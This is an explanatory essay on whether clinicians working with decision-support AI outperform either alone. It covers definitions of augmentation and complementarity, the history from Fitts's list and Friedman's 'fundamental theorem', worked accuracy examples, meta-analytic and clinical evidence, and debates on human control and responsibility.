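# Human-machine complementarity and lifecycle responsibility in high-stakes biomedical AI

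## Decision support in medicine and the claim that people and machines are complementary

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a specific patient to help them make a decision. Simple forms, such as prescribing systems that warn of interactions between two drugs, are decades old. Many newer tools use machine learning, which derives rules from past cases instead of relying on a programmer to write them.

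A risk alert estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate and notifies staff when the estimate passes a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American medical-records company Epic, uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the hospital record to do this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader classifies a scan or photograph. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores a mammogram for the likelihood of breast cancer and marks the suspicious areas. A language-model adviser responds to free text with free text. During visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, a program called AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to a large language model, which returns comments on possible errors.

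Many clinicians, professional bodies and researchers hold that decision-support software should add to what clinicians can do, and that a person should stay in control of decisions that can harm patients. They often summarize this view by calling people and machines "complementary". The word has had several meanings since the 1950s, and some of the disagreement about medical AI arises because people shift between them.

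The disagreement matters most where the stakes are high, meaning that a wrong or missing output can plausibly lead to death or lasting injury and there is little time or checking before it affects the patient. The stakes depend on how the software is used. A sepsis score can do little direct harm in a monthly quality audit, but it can do a great deal when a night nurse uses it to decide which patients to see first. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, built a similar idea into a 2014 scheme that classifies medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output determines diagnosis or treatment.

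### Measuring the tool, the clinician and the pair

A test's sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose a hospital tries a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis, and the software flags 80 of those 100 along with 180 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 80%, and so is its specificity (720 of 900), but only 80 of its 260 alerts, or 31%, are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, falls as the condition gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same tool would flag 8 of them and 198 patients without sepsis, so about one alert in 26 would be correct. Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms.

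A clinician's own decisions have a sensitivity and a specificity too, and so do the decisions of a clinician who has seen the alert. Write H for the performance of the clinician alone, M for the AI alone, and HM for the clinician with AI, all on the same measure and the same cases. Two terms then have exact meanings:

- Augmentation: HM > H. The clinician with AI performs better than the clinician alone, whether or not the AI alone would do better still.
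- Complementarity: HM > H and HM > M. The clinician with AI performs better than either alone. Some papers call this synergy.

If a clinician alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, the AI alone in 90, and the clinician with AI in 86, the result is augmentation without complementarity. The clinician gets six more cases right with the AI than without it, but four fewer than the AI alone. To distinguish augmentation from complementarity, a study must also measure how well the AI performs alone.

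HM depends on reliance, which is how far a clinician's final decision follows the AI's output. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice. Clinicians can also rely too little on the AI, as when they dismiss a true alarm after seeing too many false ones.

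### From Fitts's list to the "fundamental theorem"

The practice of listing what people and machines each do better goes back to a 1951 report on air-traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. In Fitts's list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at acting quickly, applying force smoothly, repetitive work, computation and other deductive reasoning, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. Engineers drew from this the design rule that each function should be assigned to whichever does it better.

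Medical writers still list what people and machines each do better, but some abilities have moved from the human list to the machine list. In 2012, *Towards a "4I" approach to personalized healthcare* placed pattern recognition among the human strengths that machines could not then reproduce. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, credit computers with large-scale pattern recognition and describe ethical reasoning, contextual judgement, communication and the alignment of values as irreplaceable human strengths. Earlier lists give little support for calling them irreplaceable. The word may be right for choosing values, where it is unclear how to measure whether a machine does better, but contextual judgement looks more like the abilities that have already moved.

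In a 1963 paper on allocating functions between people and machines, Nehemiah Jordan, another psychologist, attacked the whole method of comparing the two. Jordan argued that an engineer can only make the comparison by describing the human's work in terms that fit a machine. Once the description is that precise, someone can build a machine to do the work, usually better, so a fair comparison tends to leave no work for the person. Jordan concluded that people and machines are not comparable but complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, and the designer should ask how a task can use both. Jordan was claiming that they differ in kind, not predicting that a pair would outscore a machine on a shared test. By Jordan's reasoning, a machine is most likely to replace the person on a task with a clear shared score. Payne and colleagues list the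 comparative strengths of people and machines and then call the two complementary, so they use Jordan's term with the method Jordan rejected.

The early ambition for computers in medicine went beyond assisting physicians. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that the physician William Schwartz called in the early 1970s for computers to augment medical reasoning. In a 1970 article, Schwartz had also expected computers to replace some of the physician's intellectual work. INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to diagnose across the whole of internal medicine. According to Miller's (2010) *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, the program held a list of findings for every disease and gave each finding two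 numbers. "Frequency", from 1 to 5, corresponded to sensitivity, and "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, was roughly a positive predictive value. In the list for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice had a frequency of 3, because about half of patients with the disease have it, and an evoking strength of 1, because the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice.

The developers tested INTERNIST-1 in 1982 on difficult published cases. It performed impressively, but it could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared, so it could barely distinguish the few hours of appendicitis from the long course of Crohn's disease. A single case also took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, much of it used to describe the patient in the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings.

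Miller and Masarie (1990) argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that diagnostic software was little used partly because of the way it was meant to be used. In the oracle model, the clinician hands over the whole case and waits for a diagnosis. But as Miller later put it, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when faced with a hard case; they get stuck at a particular point. Quick Medical Reference (QMR) kept its predecessor's knowledge base and turned it into a set of tools that gave results in seconds or minutes. A physician could enter fever, a systolic heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and get a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, at the top. The physician could also propose a diagnosis and see which findings it explained,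 which expected findings were absent, and what to check next.

This argument rested on time, workflow and acceptance, so it would hold even if the oracle had been right more often than the physicians consulting it. Another of Miller's reasons for calling such software an adjunct to clinicians, not a replacement, is that diagnosis unfolds over weeks, through questions, examinations and sometimes a trial of treatment, rather than in a single match of findings to a disease. That reason is weaker now that a language model can question the patient directly and no longer needs a person to summarize the case for it.

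Charles Friedman's *A "Fundamental Theorem" of Biomedical Informatics* (2009) gave the field its best-known formula: a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person unassisted. In the notation above, this is HM > H. Friedman claimed augmentation and did not compare the partnership with the machine alone (M). This is unsurprising, since an "information resource" might be a database or a reference work that makes no decisions by itself. Friedman also put "better" in quotation marks, which leaves open how it should be measured.

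*Enhancing Friedman's "Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics"* (Hunter, 2010) lists Friedman's three corollaries. The first is that informatics is more about people than technology. The other two make the formula conditional, because the resource must offer something the person does not already know, and the outcome depends on an interaction between person and resource that nobody can predict in advance.

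Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected that Friedman's formula is not a theorem because nobody can deduce, demonstrate or falsify it. They also said it could be refuted in practice, since badly planned computer systems can make work worse. These objections apply to different readings of the formula. A single tool that leads clinicians into error would refute it as a universal law, but no experiment could refute it as a goal. Friedman (2013), in *Response to Maojo and Kulikowski*, treated it as a goal, explaining that the formula, first presented in a lecture in 2000, was mainly meant to call attention to the basic beliefs that hold the field together. It is therefore a mistake to cite it as evidence that clinicians do better with AI.

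Later writers have added a comparison with AI alone. *Economics and Equity of Large Language Models* pairs Friedman's question, whether experts with AI reach better insights than experts without it, with the question of whether AI with expert feedback performs better than AI without it. Answering yes to both on the same task would come close to establishing complementarity. Payne and colleagues restate Friedman accurately, then propose an extended theorem that a learning biomedical ecosystem that keeps optimising collaboration "will outperform humans or AI alone". They present this as building directly on the original, but even if people with AI outperform people alone, it does not follow that they outperform AI alone, and the article is a viewpoint that analyses no data. The extension is also harder to test, because if AI alone beats a given hospital's clinicians with AI, a defender can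 always reply that the ecosystem has not finished optimising.

### The positions of the American professional bodies

The American Medical Association (AMA) has used the term "augmented intelligence" in its policy since 2018 to stress that software should assist human intelligence, not replace it. In August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that, under this framework, individual tasks will change but the physician's lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology, will stay much the same. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop".

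The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly argued in a 2024 policy paper that AI should complement the reasoning and decision-making of physicians and other clinicians rather than replace it.

Neither position requires HM to be greater than M. A physician can be "augmented" by software and still perform worse than the software alone, and "complement and not supplant" is a rule about who decides. In the same week as the AMA framework, an opinion article in JAMA argued that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at several cognitive tasks and that keeping a human in the loop may worsen results. Axios reported that Whyte responded by doubting that performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. That may be a good reason to keep physicians, but it does not address whether their involvement worsens results.

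### Performance, control and responsibility

Three claims often appear together: that people and machines perform better as a pair, that a person should keep control, and that responsibility should extend over the whole life of a system. In *what is clinical informatics*, the Association for Academic Surgery restates Friedman's formula and then adds that the clinician's judgement is "still part of the equation", which turns a statement about performance into reassurance about control. In *Channeling the Power of Generative Health AI*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues move from the complementary strengths of people and AI to human oversight and adaptive governance. A reader can accept all of this and still want a separate argument for each claim, because one can be true when another is false.

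The claim about performance is empirical and can hold for one task but fail for another. Researchers test it by measuring how well the human alone, the machine alone and the two together perform on the same cases.

The claim about control concerns what ought to happen. Human control is a person's practical ability to understand, direct, overrule and stop a system, which is more than being formally present when it runs. Someone might want human control even if it somewhat reduces accuracy, because a test set seldom covers every kind of patient the system will be used on, or because patients want a person who is answerable to them. Better joint performance does not require a clinician to review every case. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician, and the combination may perform better than either would alone. For the cases it decides, the software is autonomous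 clinical AI, meaning that its output takes effect for a patient without a clinician reviewing that case. Human control also need not shrink as automation grows; the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions of design.

The claim about responsibility covers a system's whole lifecycle, from choosing the problem through data, design, testing, approval, use and updating to withdrawal. It applies whether or not a clinician reviews each case, and most of the work falls to people who never meet the patient. The manufacturer (called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) develops and supplies the system, and the deployer is the hospital or practice that uses it. Before relying on it, a deployer can carry out local validation, testing the system on its own patients and workflow. Afterwards someone has to watch for drift, a change over time in patients, data, practice or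 software that alters performance. A clinician responding to a single alert can do neither job, even if policy makes that clinician responsible.

Responsibility in this sense covers tasks and moral blame as well as law. Liability is narrower, covering only the legal duty to compensate for harm. For example, a hospital that never checked its sepsis alert for drift has neglected a task, even if no patient was harmed and it owes no compensation.

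## The condition under which a clinician with AI outperforms both

A clinician and an AI can improve on each other only if they make different mistakes, and in practice they do so only if the right answer tends to win when they disagree. Researchers state the goal in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a decision falls from the correct one, with zero for a perfect decision. Averaging over a set of cases gives L(H) for the clinician alone, L(M) for the AI alone and L(HM) for the clinician with AI. The pair achieves complementarity when its loss is strictly below the smaller of the two separate losses:

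L(HM) < min(L(H), L(M))

If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, this is the same as HM > H and HM > M. The general form also lets a hospital count a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. A clinician-AI pair might then make fewer errors than the AI alone and still have the higher loss, because more of its errors are missed cases.

Hospital decisions often involve more than two parties. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the definition to larger groups, where the result also depends on who takes part, in what order they interact and how the group combines their intermediate answers.

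### Different information and different capabilities

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, first measure how much a human-AI pair could gain, then how much it does gain. In their example, an AI gets 13 of 25 decisions wrong and a person gets 15 wrong, but they share only 5 of these errors. The person is right on the other 8 cases that the AI gets wrong, so someone who always picked the better of the two answers would make 5 errors instead of the AI's 13. Hemmer and colleagues call those 8 cases the inherent potential. The 5 shared errors are the collaborative potential, because the pair can only correct them by reaching an answer that neither had at the start. For example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI finds no tumour. After seeing which part of the scan mattered to the AI and comparing it with the patient's history,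 the radiologist might correctly conclude that the tumour is benign.

A real pair would achieve only some of this improvement. Hemmer and colleagues imagine one that makes 9 errors. It adopts the person's answer in 3 of the 8 cases that only the person got right and solves 3 of the 5 that neither could solve alone, but it gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. The net gain is 4 correct decisions out of a possible 13.

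Hemmer and colleagues trace the potential to two sources. People and machines may have different information. For example, an AI may have only the pixels of an X-ray, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient and read the medical record. People and machines may also have different capabilities, and so reach different conclusions from the same information. An AI can detect very small variations in large amounts of data, while a person can learn a task from a few examples and draw on a broader understanding of how the world works.

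In one experiment, people recruited online estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI used the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group had the same facts, and the other also saw a photograph of each house. The AI alone was wrong by $163,080 on average. Participants without photographs were wrong by $251,282 alone and $160,095 with the AI, which was not significantly better than the AI by itself. Those with photographs were wrong by $200,510 alone and $148,009 with the AI, which was clearly better than either alone. Although these participants were less accurate than the AI, they improved on its estimates because the photographs gave them information it lacked. They captured only 45% of the inherent potential, however.

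To test the effect of different capabilities, the researchers asked other participants to classify 15 distorted photographs of everyday things, such as dogs and cars, with help from one of two AIs. Both AIs got 26.7% of the photographs wrong, but the researchers had trained one to do well on images that people find hard. Participants working alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate fell to 24.7% with the ordinary AI and to 14.6% with the specially trained one.

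For the second result, the researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them. On the full test set, the specially trained AI had an error rate of 33.8%, compared with 26.7% for the other AI. The experiment shows that, at equal accuracy, an AI whose errors differ from a person's is more useful to that person. It does not show how much accuracy a hospital should give up to get such an AI, and neither experiment involved clinicians.

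### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge the same 100 cases. Both are right on 70, only the clinician on 10, only the AI on 15, and neither on 5. The clinician alone scores 80% and the AI alone scores 85%.

The clinician now sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Let a be the chance that the clinician sides with the AI when only the AI is right, and b the chance that the clinician sides with the AI when only the clinician was right. A good decision-maker has a high a and a low b. If the AI's advice does not change the outcome of the other cases, the pair's accuracy in per cent is:

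70 + 15a + 10(1 − b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the pair gets 70 + 12 + 6 = 88% right, more than either member gets alone.

Rearranging the formula gives two conditions. The pair beats the clinician alone when 15a > 10b, meaning the AI corrects more of the clinician's errors than it introduces. The pair beats the AI alone when 10(1 − b) > 15(1 − a), meaning the clinician corrects more AI answers than they wrongly reject. Here the clinician corrects 6 errors and rejects 3 correct answers.

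To meet both conditions, a clinician has to be able to tell at least some of the AI's errors from its correct answers. Just following the AI more or less often is not enough. If a and b are equal, the clinician sides with the AI at the same rate whether or not it is right, and the pair's score falls between 80% and 85%. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) similarly proves that a system that combines the two judgements by weight cannot achieve complementarity if the human's weight is the same for every kind of case. The weight has to rise where the algorithm is unusually weak, and it has to do so more reliably as the algorithm's average advantage grows.

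Now replace the AI with a stronger one and leave the clinician unchanged:

| | Original AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 77% |
| Only the clinician right | 10% | 3% |
| Only the AI right | 15% | 18% |
| Neither right | 5% | 2% |
| Clinician alone | 80% | 80% |
| AI alone | 85% | 95% |
| Clinician with AI (a = 0.8, b = 0.4) | 88% | 93.2% |

The same clinician, with the same a and b, now makes the AI's results worse. Out of 100 cases, the clinician corrects an average of 1.8 AI errors but rejects 3.6 correct AI answers. Even if the clinician never gave up a correct answer of their own (b = 0), they would correct only 3 errors, which would still not be enough. With b at 0.4, the pair would beat the AI only if a rose above 0.9.

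Patients treated by the pair are still better off than before, since the pair's accuracy has risen from 88% to 93.2%, far above the clinician's 80%. Complementarity has disappeared only because the AI improved more than the pair did. In practice, a clinician who saw that the AI was right 95% of the time would probably follow it more often, which would raise a and probably b too. If both reached 1, the pair would be exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

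The overlap between the clinician's and the AI's errors matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose the clinician again scores 80% and the AI 85%, but out of 100 cases both are right on 79, only the clinician on 1, only the AI on 6, and neither on 14. The same a and b now give 84.4%, just below the AI alone, and even perfect choices between the two answers would give only 86%. A study that reports only the two scores therefore doesn't show how much the clinician and the AI could gain together.

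Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish two reasons why a person and an AI together may do no better than the more accurate of the two alone. One is that the pair has little potential to improve, because one member is much more accurate or their errors overlap too much. The other is that the potential exists, but the person relies on the AI on the wrong cases. To tell these apart, they suggest comparing the person's final decisions with a statistical combination of the two members' independent judgements. If the combination beats both members and the final decisions do not, the problem is reliance. Training clinicians would help with poor reliance but could do little where there is almost nothing to gain.

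*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a model that when the human and the AI have largely overlapping information, complementarity is possible only in a middle range of AI capability. Below that range, the harm from misusing a weak AI outweighs its small benefit, and above it, the AI does better alone. The range narrows as the overlap grows. This suggests that a clinician is most likely to improve on a strong AI's accuracy by having information the AI lacks, as with the photographs of the houses.

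### The condition in clinical data

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that the two conditions in the worked example apply generally, assuming the final decision follows the human and the AI whenever they agree. The pair then outperforms both members if and only if it meets both conditions. When the AI is more accurate than the human, only the condition for beating the AI needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the human.

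They then examined seven clinical datasets in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. Some of the AIs were real and others were simulated. The paper gives the number of decisions of each kind, from which a and b follow by simple division:

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
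| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The clinicians with AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three datasets, where the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the first four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians with AI scored below it. The clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven datasets.

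Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians corrected the AI often enough but accepted its corrections too rarely. In these four datasets, clinicians switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they could have done so, but they rejected the AI's correct answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where only the AI was right. On the knee scans, they overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

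Asking clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's may have contributed, since they may be reluctant to change an answer they have already recorded. Campagner and colleagues recommend protocols that slow clinicians down, including one that requires them to give a judgement before they see the AI's. This order may protect against automation bias, but all seven datasets already used it, and automation bias was not the main problem in the four failures.

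The spinal X-ray dataset shows the largest gain but is also the smallest, with 288 decisions. Its results also contradict the assumption that the AI's advice has no effect when the AI and the clinician agree. With the AI's advice, the clinicians reached the right answer in 10 of the 14 cases where both had been wrong, and the wrong answer in 16 of the 177 where both had been right. Seeing an AI's answer can evidently make a clinician reconsider even when the AI agrees.

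### The record across 106 experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers they kept, out of 5,126, reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The experiments came from many fields, and the participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small tasks online.

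To combine such different experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On average, the human with AI scored higher than the human alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation as defined here. But the human with AI scored lower than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments did not show complementarity on average.

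The average combines two opposite results. The human-AI pair outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = +0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two experiments by the same research team illustrate the split. They used the same design, the same interface and AIs of equal accuracy:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
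|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, participants did little better than chance, so they may have had little idea which of the AI's answers to doubt. This is plausible, but the split could appear even if people judged the AI equally well in both situations. In the worked example, the pair went from beating the AI to falling short of it even though the clinician's a and b stayed the same. Accuracy figures alone cannot separate these explanations, so a study would have to report how often people changed their minds in each kind of case.

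Who makes the final decision probably also matters. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the human did. People who start from their own answer and change it only when persuaded can fairly easily improve on their own record. If they were already better than the AI, that improvement is enough for complementarity. If the AI was better, the same habit leads them to reject many of its correct answers. The clinical datasets fit this pattern. The AI corrected more of the clinicians' errors than it introduced in all seven, but the clinicians did the same for the AI's errors in only three.

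The kind of task also mattered. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnostic experiments, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = +0.19), but it rested on only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work often includes routine parts that people can hand to the AI. Writing a clinical letter may be closer to this kind of work than making a diagnosis is. Neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence made a reliable difference on average.

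These averages do not predict the result in any particular hospital, because the experiments varied widely and researchers may have chosen tasks that do not represent ordinary work. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, though these could be some of the best candidates for collaboration. They doubt that publication bias explains the negative result, because journals would more likely favour studies in which people and AI succeed together. Clinical trials of AI advice give more direct evidence about medicine.

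The AI systems in these experiments also predate June 2023, when the search for studies ended. The overall figure of −0.23 depends partly on how many experiments involved an AI that was better than the participants. On tasks where AI has since overtaken people, −0.54 is probably the better starting point. Newer systems might still do better than this suggests, because a clinician can question a language model about its reasoning, whereas many older tools gave only a label and a score. We cannot tell from experiments on the older tools whether such exchanges help people find the AI's errors or only make its answers more persuasive.

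### Whether people had a chance to learn

To tell an AI's errors from its correct answers, people need some way to find out when it has been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on the correct answers in any of their experimental conditions. The typical study had a single session, about 30 cases, and no practice or feedback.

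The results looked better where people received feedback (g = +0.12) than where they did not (g = −0.17), although the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger among studies that also explained the AI's answers. Those studies showed a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and an estimated gain with it (g = +0.30). Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI was reliable. This would account for why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average.

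The evidence is suggestive at best. The estimated gain with both feedback and explanations comes from 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study in the set compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the results did not change when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

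How well a person and an AI perform together also depends on what the person learns about the AI. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. This can bring the pair's performance up to the AI's. To outperform the AI, people must also learn which cases it tends to get wrong.

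That kind of learning is often difficult in medicine. A radiologist who recalls a patient for more tests may learn the result within weeks, but a missed cancer can take years to appear, and the radiologist who missed it may never find out. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. An experiment that reveals the correct answer after every case may therefore show what clinicians could achieve with good feedback, but not what they would achieve in an ordinary hospital.

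### Whether complementarity is the right standard

Even a pair that meets the formal condition may not be worth using. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four objections to treating complementarity as the standard for medical and other AI:

- It has little theory behind it. Different information and different capabilities explain why a person and an AI disagree, but they do not explain how the person reconciles the two answers.
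- It is available only in hindsight. Measuring it requires the correct answers, so it cannot tell a clinician whom to believe about the patient in the room, and a past result may not hold after a software update.
- It covers only relative accuracy. A poor clinician and a poor AI can achieve complementarity by being slightly less poor together, and a good average can hide unequal results for different groups of patients.
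- It ignores the size of the gain and the cost of achieving it, such as longer decisions, more training and closer monitoring.

The objection about theory is weaker now that Campagner and colleagues have stated exactly when a clinician-AI pair succeeds. It still applies to the psychology, because their theorem does not explain why one group of clinicians accepts 81% of the useful corrections and another only 16%. The point about hindsight applies equally to sensitivity, specificity and every other measure that depends on knowing the correct answers. That point is a good reason not to use complementarity to guide decisions at the bedside, but a hospital can still use it to choose between systems.

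The objection about relative accuracy is the most serious for medicine. A loss function can give more weight to the worst errors, but averages can still hide groups of patients for whom the pairing lowers accuracy. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients resemble the first column of the worked example and 10% resemble the second. Overall, the clinician alone scores 80%, the AI alone 86% and the pair about 88.5%, so the hospital can truthfully report complementarity. But for the smaller group, adding the clinician to the AI lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.2%.

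Ferrario and colleagues answer the objection about cost with a formula. They take the reduction in loss compared with the better member of the pair and subtract λ times the cost of working together, where λ is the reduction in loss needed to justify each unit of cost. In the first worked example, the pair makes 3 fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI alone. If the clinician's review takes five minutes a case, the hospital spends 500 minutes to avoid 3 errors, or about 167 minutes for each. That time could be well spent if each error is a missed cancer, but wasted if each is a slightly misjudged follow-up date. Someone has to make that judgment by choosing λ, and the formula makes the choice explicit.

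Ferrario and colleagues want to keep complementarity as one sign that a process is reliable. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. On this view, a patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis from a clinician with AI if the way the two work together is reliable for that task. Evidence of this includes a record of outperforming either the clinician or the AI alone, sound validation, performance across patient groups, staff training, monitoring and control of software updates.

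Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability in this sense. If an AI never made a mistake on a task, no clinician working with it could outperform it, but a clinician who always followed it would be part of a very reliable process. A clinician and an AI could also outperform either one alone and still be too inaccurate to use. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, since companies might then optimize for it and neglect everything else.

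The proposal is sensible but less precise than a test of complementarity, which a team can fail. Reliability comes in degrees, and Ferrario and colleagues say that the weight of each sign depends on the context. A hospital whose clinicians make an AI's results worse could therefore cite its excellent training and monitoring as evidence of reliability. For this reason, the comparison with the AI alone should stay in the evidence, even if it does not decide the matter. The proposal also leaves open why a clinician should be involved in the case of the perfect AI. The process would be just as accurate without the clinician, so any reason to keep the clinician would have to come from something other than accuracy.

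Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, go further and make complementarity the aim of working with AI, arguing that people could otherwise rely on whichever member was better. They divide a human–AI team's work into reasoning, memory and attention, and add the rules that coordinate them. For each part, they list the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines, much as Fitts did, and propose a way to combine them. In attention, for example, the AI monitors continuously for anomalies and people interpret the unusual ones. They recommend setting goals and limits in advance, giving each member a defined role, agreeing on how to handle disagreements, and reviewing errors together afterwards.

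This advice covers practical matters that a formula leaves out, and the rules for disagreement bear directly on a and b. But Gonzalez and colleagues do not say how much any of these measures should help, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. Ferrario and colleagues criticize the framework as too general to prescribe a design. Gonzalez and colleagues also place classification and diagnosis under uncertainty in the "sweet spot" for human–AI teams, although the meta-analysis they cite found that, on tasks with a fixed set of options, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

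Gonzalez and colleagues also argue that people must keep authority over consequential decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. That argument does not depend on the pair being more accurate, so it applies equally to the stronger AI in the worked example, where giving the clinician the final say results in 1.8 fewer correct decisions in every 100.

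## How clinicians use machine advice on a single case

In the worked example, a is the chance that a clinician sides with the AI when only the AI is right, and b is the chance that the clinician sides with the AI when only the clinician was right. Both depend on whether the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the advice, how the AI presents the advice, and how much time the clinician has during the consultation to compare the two.

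### One consultation, step by step

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a case that physicians in Germany and Norway had to solve in a recent trial of diagnostic software called ALLIANCE. A 61-year-old man has ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and redness in both eyes. He has Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the eyes and inner ear that most physicians never see.

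When a patient has joint pain, red eyes and hearing loss, the first two symptoms might lead a physician to suspect reactive arthritis, which is joint inflammation that follows an infection elsewhere in the body. That diagnosis does not explain the hearing loss, but a physician who already has it in mind may attribute the hearing loss to age. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a first idea or figure to pull later judgements towards it.

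Suppose the AI correctly puts Cogan syndrome at the top of its list of possible diagnoses. A physician who sees the list before thinking about the case will tend to anchor on the AI's answer and look for findings that fit it. That helps in this case, but it would do harm if the AI were wrong.

The physician then compares the two diagnoses, ideally by asking which explains more of the findings and which test would distinguish between them. This takes time and some knowledge of both diseases. A physician who lacks either may instead judge the AI's answer by how fluent it is or how the AI did last time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found some in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the AI make an error, even though its performance was still within the expected range.

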